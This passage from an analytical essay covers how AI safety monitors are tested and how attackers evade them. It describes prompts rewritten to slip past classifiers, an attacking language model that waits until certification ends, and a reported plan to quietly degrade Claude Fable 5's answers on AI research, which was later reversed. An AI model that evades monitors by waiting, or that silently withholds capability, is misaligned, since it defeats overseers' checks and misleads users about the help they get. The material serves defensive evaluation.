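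Measuring lost accuracy requires labels. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) reports that a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe category and 13 risk categories was 78.5% accurate on plainly worded prompts and 59.1% accurate on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. A score-based alarm might have detected the rewriting, but it couldn't have measured the 19-point drop.

Real attacks are also much rarer than in Leong's streams, where every prompt after the change was of the new kind. In a simulation with fewer new prompts, CUSUM took 88 prompts to raise an alarm when the new kind made up 12% of traffic and 931 when it made up 4%. Cutting the share to a third increased the delay about elevenfold, slightly more than the ninefold increase the inverse-square law predicts. In the running example, attacks are only 0.01% of traffic. If the law held at that rate, detection would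 take about 150 million prompts, or nearly 29 years. CUSUM's false alarm rate on varied traffic is also unclear. It was close to 100% in one of Leong's runs and under 7% in another, and Leong doesn't claim to know which is right.

Comparing two classifiers worked better against attacks aimed at one of them. Leong ran an automated search on 100 prompts to make the first classifier score them as safe, and 49 ended up that way. A second classifier, which the search had not targeted, then scored those 49. An alarm sounded if the two scores differed by more than they did for 95% of unaltered inputs. With Llama Guard as the second classifier, this caught 37 of the 49 prompts, or 75.5%. The best single choice of second classifier caught 46, or 93.9%. Random text of the same length set off the alarm with Llama Guard only 12% of the time, so strange-looking text can't explain most of the detections.

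The alarm works only when the second classifier gives a different answer. When both classifiers judged a prompt harmful, disagreement detected only one case in 50, although the first classifier would flag those prompts anyway. An attack that makes both classifiers report a safe score is more serious. With full access to two closely related classifiers, Leong's search did this for six of the 13 prompts that both had originally judged harmful. Keeping the second classifier secret should make this harder.

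### A guarantee no procedure can give

A developer might want more than an alarm, such as a guarantee that harmful requests will never make up more than 2% of what the monitor lets through. Kotte proves that one version of this guarantee is impossible for a system that releases or withholds a language model's answers and learns whether an answer was wrong only after releasing it. Such a system cannot guarantee that, with a stated probability, the share of wrong answers among those released will never exceed a limit.

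Suppose a system must keep the error rate among its released answers below a fixed limit at all times. An adversary controls which answers are wrong, and the system must decide whether to release each answer before knowing if it is correct. The adversary can make the first released answer wrong, which immediately puts the error rate at 100%. The system can therefore be certain of staying below the limit only if it releases nothing. Otherwise, the probability that it exceeds the limit is at least the probability that it ever releases an answer. The same argument applies to a monitor meant to keep harmful requests below 2% of those it lets through at all times.

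Kotte attributes the failure to the missing outcomes, but the proof doesn't depend on outcomes being missing. Even a system that learned the truth about every withheld answer would have to release its first answer without knowing whether it was correct. An adversary could make all the earlier answers correct and that one wrong. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds at every moment, including the first release, against an adversary with no limits. It doesn't rule out a valid alarm or a bound on the average risk so far, because both allow for harm occurring before the evidence shows it.

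Kotte's experiments suggest that missing outcomes still matter in practice. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and ran them on another where the error rate was far above the target. A system with fixed thresholds exceeded the target in 14 tests, as did one that adjusted its threshold using only the outcomes of released answers. A system that used every outcome, including those of withheld answers, exceeded it in none, because it could gather evidence about the risk without releasing the answers. This system withheld answers whenever it couldn't show that the risk was low enough, but it released 65% to 97% of answers on easier data.

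## What if attackers hold back until testing ends?

An attacker who knows that a developer is testing a monitor can behave normally until the test ends. Defeat devices in cars worked this way, keeping emissions within the limits during official tests and allowing higher emissions on the road.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Inderjeet Singh of Fujitsu Research calculates how much harm attackers can do by holding back until testing ends. The result concerns certification, a decision that a system has passed its tests and can operate without further checks. It assumes that the attacker can see when certification happens and still has access afterwards, and that nobody can withdraw the certification. Before certification, everything the tester observes must look exactly as it would if there were no attacker.

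### Two identical test records

Suppose two copies of a system go through the same test, one with no attacker and one with an attacker who does nothing until testing ends. If both copies get the same inputs and the same luck, including any random choices the tester makes, their test records will be identical, so either both pass at the same moment or neither does. Once the attacker starts, the second copy fails more often.

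Statisticians call this a coupling argument because it compares two random processes by giving them the same chance events. It applies to every test, even one that chooses each question based on earlier answers, because no test can distinguish between two identical records.

Let H be the number of unchecked uses after certification, v the failure rate under attack, p the failure rate without one, and g the chance that a clean system fails to get certified. The expected number of extra failures is at least

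H(v − p)(1 − g)

An attack adds v − p failures per unchecked use on average, and the attacker gets those uses only if the system passes. With H = 1,000, v = 5%, p = 0.1% and g = 5%, the attacker causes an average of about 47 extra failures, compared with about one failure in total without an attack.

A stricter test reduces the expected number of extra misses only by failing more good systems. Suppose the monitor in the running example misses one attack in 1,000. It then has a 74% chance of catching 300 attacks in a row, the record a developer needs to show a miss rate below 1%. If the developer then stops checking for a year, or 520 attacks, and attackers use a method they held back that raises the miss rate to 10%, the expected number of extra misses is 520 × 0.099 × 0.74, or about 38. Requiring 600 catches in a row would cut this to 28, but the monitor would then fail the test 45% of the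 time.

More precise tests don't help either. In one of Singh's simulated tasks, the reference failure rate was 45%. Ruling out a rise of one percentage point would take about 22,900 trials, but the experiment allowed only 40. Even after 22,900 trials, the same formula would apply to the unchecked uses that followed.

The sequential tests described earlier limit the chance of certifying a system that fails often during the test. Their guarantees still hold when attackers wait, because the system doesn't fail often during the test. Singh also proves that waiting is the attacker's best plan against a likelihood-ratio test, provided that attacks have no lasting effects and the attacker can start or stop them without penalty. Attacking early can only add failures to the record, which delays certification.

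A weakness can also escape a test because it rarely comes up there. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives limits for this case, which can arise without anyone knowing when testing ends. Suppose a method makes up 0.1% of attacks during testing and 20% afterwards, and the monitor either always catches it or always misses it. A test on 300 attacks has a 74% chance of containing no examples of the method. If it contains none, the developer can't tell whether the method will add 0 or 20 percentage points to the later miss rate, and a guess of 10 would be off by 10 points either way. Testing on about 3,000 attacks would give a 95% chance of seeing the method at least once, but no number of tests is enough if the attacker never uses the method before certification.

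### Simulated robots and a banking agent

Singh tried the waiting strategy in simulations. In RoCo, where language models direct robots that work together, an automated attacker stayed inactive until it observed certification. In one run, violations, meaning commands that brought two robots closer than a set distance, occurred in 34 of the 36 episodes after certification, compared with 9 of 40 in the runs that set the reference rate.

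That test was easy to pass. Three clean episodes were enough, because it was designed to exclude only violation rates of 88% or more. The attack also worked less well in a second robot task, where violations occurred in 14 of 31 episodes after certification, nearly the same share as in the reference runs (18 of 40).

A randomised experiment with a banking agent gives stronger evidence. Singh took 48 test histories that had ended in certification and continued each one twice with the same four tasks, once with the attack and once without, in random order. With the attack, the agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks. Without it, 191 tasks had no violations and one timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the attack caused an average of 1.98 extra violations per four-task run (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29).

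### Withdrawing the certificate

The bound no longer applies if somebody keeps checking the system and can shut it down. In another experiment, Singh gave the banking agent 24 tasks in each of 48 deployments, and an alarm ended the deployment permanently. The attacker knew the alarm's rule and could see how much evidence it had accumulated. Average violations per deployment still fell from 12.00 to 3.81, and the alarm never sounded in 48 deployments without an attack.

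The alarm also reduced the amount of work the agent completed. It stopped 45 of the 48 attacked deployments, and the average number of tasks carried out fell from 24 to 12.21. Doing fewer tasks accounts for most of the drop in violations. If the agent had continued to violate a goal in half its tasks, it would have committed about 6.1 violations in 12.21 tasks. Stopping early therefore accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and a lower rate of violations per task accounts for the other 2.3.

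The alarm used a likelihood-ratio test that averages the evidence over many feared failure rates, which makes smaller increases in the failure rate harder to hide. In the same experiment, a test with a single feared rate allowed 4.71 violations per deployment.

Singh proves that, with the averaged test, failures above the reference rate grow roughly with the square root of the number of uses, whatever the attacker does. This limit is very loose when failures are rare. For 1,000 uses, a reference rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it allows 361 excess failures, far more than the 47 in the earlier example. An alarm would usually come much sooner. A likelihood-ratio test designed for a jump from 0.1% to 5%, with an alarm threshold of 20, would stop that attack after an average of about 28 uses and one or two failures.

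This calculation assumes that someone confirms each failure immediately. If the service handles 100 uses a day and confirmation takes a month, all 1,000 uses will be over before anyone confirms the first failure. Revocation also comes too late when a single failure could cause a disaster.

### Inspections at random times

In the 1960s, arms-control researchers began studying a similar problem, in which a country can obey a treaty while inspectors are present and break it after they leave. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the resulting field, which also covers auditing and environmental controls. An inspection game extends an ordinary statistical test to a subject who chooses how to behave in response to the test.

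*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) exactly solves one version of this problem, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. The other side sees each inspection and can count how many remain. If the inspector publicly commits to the right random schedule, the other side's best response is to obey the rules until the last inspection and break them at every opportunity afterwards.

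Suppose the inspector has three inspections to use in 12 months. Using them all in the first three months, like a developer who tests only before launch, leaves nine months for violations. If the inspector instead picks three months uniformly at random, an average of 2.25 months remain after the last inspection. If the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from one successful violation, a schedule weighted towards later months reduces that average to about 1.7 months.

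All these violations happen because the other side knows when the inspections have run out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. A developer can do the same by auditing a random sample of traffic every week with no end date. But von Stengel's model assumes that an inspection always detects a violation in progress, while an audit of 1% of traffic would find only about one missed attack in 100.

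### Hiding when testing ends

A developer could also keep the end of testing secret. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) shows that some secrecy is essential in a closely related problem. In that problem, a player tries out strategies in practice games against an opponent who learns from each game. The player then either picks a strategy for the next game or declines to pick. For a developer, a strategy could be a version of a monitor and a win could be a blocked attack.

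Suppose the player wants at most a 5% chance of picking a strategy whose chance of winning has already fallen below a target. If the player uses only the results to decide when to stop, the opponent can work out the stopping point and adapt just before the next game. Every pick would then be wrong, so the player can keep to the 5% limit only by picking a strategy at most 5% of the time. The player can't pick more often against an opponent who never adapts, because the results up to the stopping point look the same.

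The player can solve this by making the stopping time depend on a random number the opponent can't see. The opponent could still choose a moment in advance and adapt then, so the chance of stopping and picking a strategy at any particular moment can't exceed 5%. To have a 95% chance of picking a good strategy, the player must spread the decision over at least 19 possible moments.

This protection requires a lot of data. Against an opponent who never changes, cutting the permitted chance of error from 5% to 0.5% takes less than twice as many practice games. Lyu and Xu prove that the same cut takes about ten times as many if the opponent might adapt. The strategy also has to stay above the target for that long. If the opponent can learn to beat it sooner, no procedure can meet both requirements, however many games the player plays.

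Lyu and Xu tested their method on recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot that learns to predict its opponent. After round 100 of each match, their procedure replaced the person and tried three simple strategies, such as repeating the previous move, to find one that would still have at least a 55% chance of winning the next round. With up to 80 rounds of practice, it picked such a strategy in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for a likelihood-ratio test. In most replays, it picked nothing. With up to 200 rounds, its success rate fell to 1.6%, and the likelihood-ratio test never picked anything. The larger budget made the procedure begin with a trial of 32 rounds instead of two, which gave the bot more time to learn.

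Keeping the end of testing secret may not work for long, because attackers can look for signs that it has ended. Singh hid the certification from an attacking language model but gave it a hint before each task about whether testing was over, and the hint was correct 80% of the time. The model's average estimate of the probability that testing was over was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. With random hints, the estimates were 14% and 49%, apparently because the model also used the time elapsed. It caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks with useful hints and 1.41 with random ones, though the difference could be due to chance if tasks with no valid result are counted in the least favourable way. Hiding the certification at best reduced the harm, because the model still attacked when it had to guess.

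### Which attackers would wait?

Singh's bound assumes that one attacker controls when every attack begins. Ordinary misuse comes from many people who don't coordinate, and most of them have no reason to wait for a developer's test to end. Their attempts give the developer evidence about the methods they use. One person who saves a method until the test ends can still do damage in proportion to the number of attacks they send. In the running example, the miss rate would rise to about 10% if one of the ten weekly attacks came from such a person and always got through. It would rise further if others learned the method.

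*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice facing someone who has a secret way into a computer system. Waiting makes more sense if using the method is likely to expose it, if it will probably keep working while unused, and if a few opportunities are worth much more than the rest. If every opportunity is worth about the same, as in the paper's example of a criminal with stolen credit card details, the attacker should use the method immediately and for as long as it works.

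Some fraudsters wait so that they can steal more. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) describes criminals who open credit accounts under invented identities, behave like good customers until their credit limits rise, then spend up to the limit and never repay. According to the Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme*, others spend the money quickly without making any payments, but waiting can be more lucrative. A lender that judges these accounts by their payment history is in the same position as the tester with two identical records.

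An attacker might also want to save a jailbreak for dangerous biology questions, because they may need it only once. Similarly, if a bug bounty has a public end date, a malicious participant can choose to claim the reward or keep the method secret until it ends.

Axelrod and Iliev's formula shows how much an attacker can gain by waiting. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of still working after each use and a 90% chance of still working after each month without use. Each month, the possible gain is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and the attacker values next month's gains at 90% of this month's. Using the method every month while it lasts has an expected value of 11.5. Using it only in months when the gain is at least 16 raises this to 18.6.

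A developer can make waiting less attractive by changing the monitor often or paying red-teamers to look for the same weaknesses. If an unused method had only a 50% chance of surviving each month, the attacker would do best to use it whenever the gain was at least 8. The method's expected value would fall from 18.6 to 12.8. The developer would probably also see it sooner, because the attacker would use it in half of all months instead of a third.

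## How can developers keep their evidence from going out of date?

Developers can keep their evidence useful for longer, even though they can't stop attackers from adapting, by fixing weaknesses sooner, so that each new attack method works for less time, and by making it harder for attackers to learn what the monitor misses. They can also state their results in a way that shows when those results stop applying.

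### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a jailbreak filter can block a new method after a single successful attack. The researchers retrained the filter using one successful example from each of six published jailbreak methods. Because one example is too little to learn from, they had a language model try up to 1,000 times per method to write variations on it, then trained the filter on the variations together with harmless queries.

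Averaged over three guarded models, retraining cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6%. For altered versions of each method that the filter had not seen, the success rate fell by 93.6%. The researchers had set the threshold to keep the refusal rate on harmless queries about the same, so the filter didn't improve just by flagging more of everything. Much of the improvement came from training on the variations. When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when they used the variations.

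The researchers chose the altered versions in advance and didn't design them to beat the retrained filter, so the result has the same weaknesses as any score on stored attacks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a slightly more realistic test on about 16,000 prompts from its private red-teaming programme. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Real people wrote those later prompts, but they were still trying to get past the old classifier. The new classifier also flagged more harmless material. On one set of advanced biology questions, for example, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

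Anthropic needed only 30 to 40 minutes to train the new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, though deploying it could take days. But this work can start only once the developer knows about the jailbreak, so an attack that nobody recognises never leads to a fix. Peng and colleagues assume that a reviewer, or a classifier too slow to run in real time, will recognise each successful attack after the model has answered.

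### Timing the whole response

A developer can divide its response into three intervals and measure each one.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | A new method first succeeds | The developer knows about it |
| Time to patch | The developer knows about it | The fix protects every user |
| Time to bypass | The fix protects every user | An attack gets past the fix |

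The start of the first interval is usually unknown at the time. Once the developer has a fix, it can run the updated monitor over stored logs to look for earlier uses of the method. The earliest use it finds gives only a minimum for the time to notice, because the updated monitor may miss some earlier uses.

The developer should also estimate how much harm attackers did before the fix. Suppose attackers in the running example find a method that always gets through and use it twice a week. The developer immediately learns of one in four successful attacks and needs three days to patch the monitor. On average, about five attacks succeed: four up to and including the first one the developer learns of, and nearly one more before the patch. Patching in one day instead of three would prevent about half an attack, while learning of half the successful attacks instead of a quarter would prevent two.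 If every report took a month to arrive, nearly nine more attacks would succeed. This developer should therefore spend more on noticing attacks than on patching faster.

Delay does more harm when attacks spread. In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Stein, Chen and Mangla describe a phishing attack that took over accounts and used them to send more phishing messages. Its volume therefore grew exponentially until Facebook's system detected it in the eighth hour. They argue that speed can matter more than accuracy. In their example, a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

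Counting successful attacks treats them all as equally harmful. Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks has five levels, each several times more serious than the one below, so one critical jailbreak could outweigh many minor ones. These ratings go out of date because they depend on what attackers could do without the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. That jailbreak would have rated as severe before other tools could find the flaw, but it would rate zero now that every scanner detects it.

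### How long do fixes last?

In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks for its guarded models would generally be public knowledge on at most one day in every five to ten. If N is the average time to notice a public jailbreak, P the time to patch it and U the time until the next one appears, the share of days on which one is available is

(N + P) / (N + P + U)

If a developer takes three days in total to notice and patch a vulnerability, each fix must last at least 27 days on average to keep the monitor vulnerable no more than one day in ten. If noticing and patching take ten days, each fix must last at least 90 days on average. Anthropic's report says that adjusting a classifier can often be done in 1 to 10 days, but gives no figure for how long the fixes last.

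Each fix provides only one observation of U. If ten fixes last an average of 30 days, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about 18 to 63 days, assuming that bypasses occur at a constant rate. If the developer takes three days to notice and patch each bypass, jailbreaks would then be available on about 5% to 15% of days. The ten cycles would take about eleven months, so a developer could roughly check a prediction like Anthropic's within a year. If the developer replaces a fix before anyone gets past it, the observation is censored, as it is when a red-teamer's campaign ends without a break.

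These measures remain useful when the monitor keeps changing. If the developer in the running example patches its monitor every week, there are only ten confirmed attacks on each version, far too few to estimate a detection rate. But the developer can still combine response times from all versions, provided its procedures stay much the same.

Red-teamers can test a developer's response to jailbreaks before launch, but an ordinary exercise may be misleading. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Someone building a weapon may be able to use only a few answers a day, so a daily patch could stop them early. But a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak can get every test question answered before the first patch. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest patching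 during the test every 24 hours or after every three answers, whichever comes first.

For cases where jailbreaks are so rare that the test includes hardly any patches, Clymer and colleagues propose making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers, to see how each one fares as the developer patches. This provides more data on how well patches work, though less than the same number of separate discoveries would.

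### Making attackers learn more slowly

Stein and colleagues divide the contest between attackers and developers into four phases:

1. An attack succeeds and nobody has detected it.
2. The developer has detected the attack and is preparing a response.
3. The response works and the attackers haven't noticed.
4. The attackers have noticed and are changing their method.

The developer wants to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two, which together make up the adaptation time.

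A developer can lengthen the fourth phase by basing its monitor on things that are expensive for attackers to change. Phishers on Facebook once sent messages with predictable subject lines, then disguised the text when Facebook filtered them. Facebook then also used the senders' internet addresses and reports from users. Attackers needed networks of hijacked computers to get around the address checks, and these cost much more than new wording.

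Hiding the response lengthens the third phase. On Facebook, someone using a suspected phishing account could still see the phishing messages they had sent, but the intended victims could not. This protects victims and can also give the developer more evidence. If it kept attackers in the running example on the same method for eight weeks instead of four, the developer could collect 80 attacks by that method instead of 40. If the monitor caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall from 7.2% to 3.7%.

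Stein and colleagues mention that a system can delay some responses or carry them out in batches. Suppose an attacker has 20 wordings to try and one of them gets past the monitor. If the service refuses each bad request openly, the attacker needs about ten attempts on average, which might take an hour. If the service instead hides its decisions and closes offending accounts once a week, an attacker with one account at a time can test only one wording a week, because an attacker who tried several and lost the account couldn't tell which ones the monitor had caught. The search then takes about ten weeks. But an attacker with 20 accounts could still finish in one week, so batching works best when accounts are hard to get.

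Delay is dangerous if the attacks succeed in the meantime. If the monitor in the running example catches nine attacks a week but the developer acts only on Sundays, all nine attackers may get what they wanted. For requests that could cause serious harm, the developer has to block the answer immediately, even though the attacker learns from the refusal, and can delay only closing the account.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

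A chatbot can hide its decision by giving a worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this to people seeking help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safeguards, as saying the limits would "not be visible to the user". In contrast, users were notified when Fable 5's safeguards for hacking and biology switched them to a weaker model.

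Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers objected within hours, including safety experts who usually agree with the company. Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. It later updated the system card to say that affected requests go to an Opus model instead.

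The episode doesn't show how much of the anger was about secrecy, because many critics also objected to restricting AI research at all. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. People might object less to hidden limits on help with weapons. Still, the reaction shows that a measure affecting one request in 3,000 can damage trust among people it never targeted, because they can't be sure their own answers are unaffected.

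Hidden limits also make a monitor harder to measure. Users who don't know about a false positive can't report it, and outside researchers may mistake a limited answer for the best the model can do. If the monitor in the running example limited 30 of its 100,000 weekly requests (0.03%), and even if those included all ten attacks, 20 legitimate users would get worse answers every week, and few would know to complain.

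A developer can keep some details of its monitoring secret without deceiving users. It can announce which subjects it restricts and tell users whenever it refuses a request, while keeping confidential its thresholds, the monitor's scores and which requests it audits. Attackers will still learn from refusals, but more slowly than if they could see how close each attempt came to getting through.

### Who reacts to whom?

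Developers can use game theory to work out when responding faster gives them an advantage. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer looks for the changes that get a message past the filter with the least effort, and the developer then designs a filter to account for those changes.

Later researchers mostly assumed that the developer moves first and attackers react at once. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) point out that the order depends on who updates more often. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can tailor their messages to it. If the developer retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to consider how the filter will react. In both cases the slower side leads, meaning that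 it commits to a choice and the faster side responds. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two sides settle into the outcome expected when the slower one leads.

Suppose there are two methods of attack, and the developer can focus its monitor on either one. The monitor catches 90% of attacks that use the method it focuses on and 40% of attacks that use the other.

| Side that updates faster | What attackers do | Detection rate |
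|---|---|---|
| Attackers | All use the method the monitor neglects | 40% |
| Developer | Split evenly between the two methods | 65% |

When the developer is faster, attackers can't gain by favouring one method, because the developer would refocus the monitor and catch more than 65%. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as it is here, reacting is never worse than committing first. A slow developer could also reach 65% by choosing the monitor's focus at random for each request, since attackers would then have no neglected method to switch to.

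Frequent retraining doesn't make a developer faster if its labels are old. Suppose attackers switch between the two methods every four weeks and attacks take four weeks to confirm. Even if the developer retrains the monitor daily, the newest labels will always come from the method attackers have just abandoned, and the detection rate will be 40% again. This problem doesn't arise in Zrnic and colleagues' model because the developer can always learn from the attackers' current behaviour. In practice, developers have to notice and patch an attack in less time than attackers take to adapt.

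When the two sides' interests are only partly opposed, both can do better if the developer reacts. One example from Zrnic and colleagues resembles a lender predicting repayment by multiplying each applicant's reported score by a weight. If applicants report their scores honestly, the best weight is 1. Each applicant wants the highest possible prediction and can inflate their score by up to 2 points.

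If the lender commits to a weight first, applicants add the full 2 points. The lender's best weight is then 1/(1 + 2²), or 0.2, and inflation raises each prediction by 0.4. If the lender reacts faster, applicants know that adding m points will reduce the weight to 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is m/(1 + m²), which is largest when they add only 1 point and gain 0.5. The lender's average loss from inflation, measured as half the squared error, also falls from 0.40 to 0.25. This result depends on a very simple model. A real lender could remove the effect of uniform inflation by subtracting the same number of points from everyone's score.

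### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Their main claim is that the safeguards keep the expected harm from the assistant below a threshold. The argument covers "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

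The developer estimates expected harm per year as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the harm by making each stage take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If red-teaming shows that evading the safeguards adds 40 days, reaching the same point takes 60. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get that far by four-fifths.

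A new universal jailbreak could suddenly remove those 40 extra days. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues with example settings, the estimated risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. The developer in their example promises to correct the problem within one month of identifying it, either by improving the safeguards or by restricting access. It also keeps paying red-teamers after launch to keep its estimates of the effort attackers need current.

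Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and describe the one-month limit as arbitrary. The argument also fails if an attacker can cause serious harm within days or with only a few answers. In that case, the developer would have to show that the safeguards stop nearly all attacks, because it couldn't rely on fixing the safeguards in time.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar process. Developers should state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume. They should then describe the safeguards, document the evidence and plan regular reassessments. Finally, they should decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, so good results at launch aren't enough without a plan to reassess them.

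Anthropic lists developments that would make it reconsider its argument, including public universal jailbreaks, changes in how long an attacker would need access to the model, and signs that jailbreaks are worth more to buyers than the company's bounty, which paid up to $26,000. If such a development could materially weaken the argument, a designated officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The published report sets no numerical thresholds for these signals, so outsiders can't tell exactly what would count as material.

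### A claim with an expiry date

Suppose the monitor in the running example has caught 300 confirmed attacks in a row. The developer could describe this badly:

> Our monitor catches more than 99% of attacks.

Nobody could tell from this sentence which attacks the developer counted or what would prove it wrong. It would also look just as true a year later. A better statement would be:

> Version 4 of our monitor caught all 300 of the attacks from 2 February to 30 August 2026 that we had confirmed by 30 November. If those attacks were independent and correctly labelled, we can be 95% confident that the monitor missed less than 1% of attacks from the mix of methods then in use. In November, six paid testers who knew how the monitor works spent 600 hours trying to get past it and failed. This claim covers attackers working alone with less than $30,000. It expires on 28 December 2026. We will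 withdraw it earlier if two of the next 40 confirmed attacks get through, if anyone shows us a working bypass, or if we change the monitor or the model it guards.

The three months between August and November allow time for late reports. On the schedule that Ant International measured, about 94% of fraud reports would have arrived by then. But the evidence from real attackers is already three months old, so the developer also needs the testers' more recent results. If testers like these find breaks at a constant rate, 600 hours without a break implies, with 95% confidence, that they need more than about 200 hours on average to find one.

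The developer can calculate how reliable the withdrawal signal is. If the miss rate is still 1%, there is about a 6% chance that at least two of the next 40 attacks will get through, and the developer will withdraw a claim that was nearly correct. If the miss rate has risen to 10%, there is about a 92% chance that the signal will appear. But it can appear only after someone confirms the misses, which may take months or never happen. The expiry date limits how long the claim stays in effect without a signal.

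A developer has to retire its claim about a monitor's effectiveness when the monitor changes, even if the change is an improvement. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained version introduced in August switched users to a weaker model about 85% less often for biology questions. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests. But even if no attack had ever beaten the old filter, that would be little evidence that the new one catches attacks disguised as the ordinary questions it now allows. Rerunning the old attacks wouldn't provide the missing evidence, so the developer needs people to try to get past the new version.

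The developer should decide in advance what to do when a claim lapses, such as using a broader filter or restricting access to the model. Otherwise, it may have to run the monitor without a valid claim for another 30 weeks while it collects 300 new attacks.
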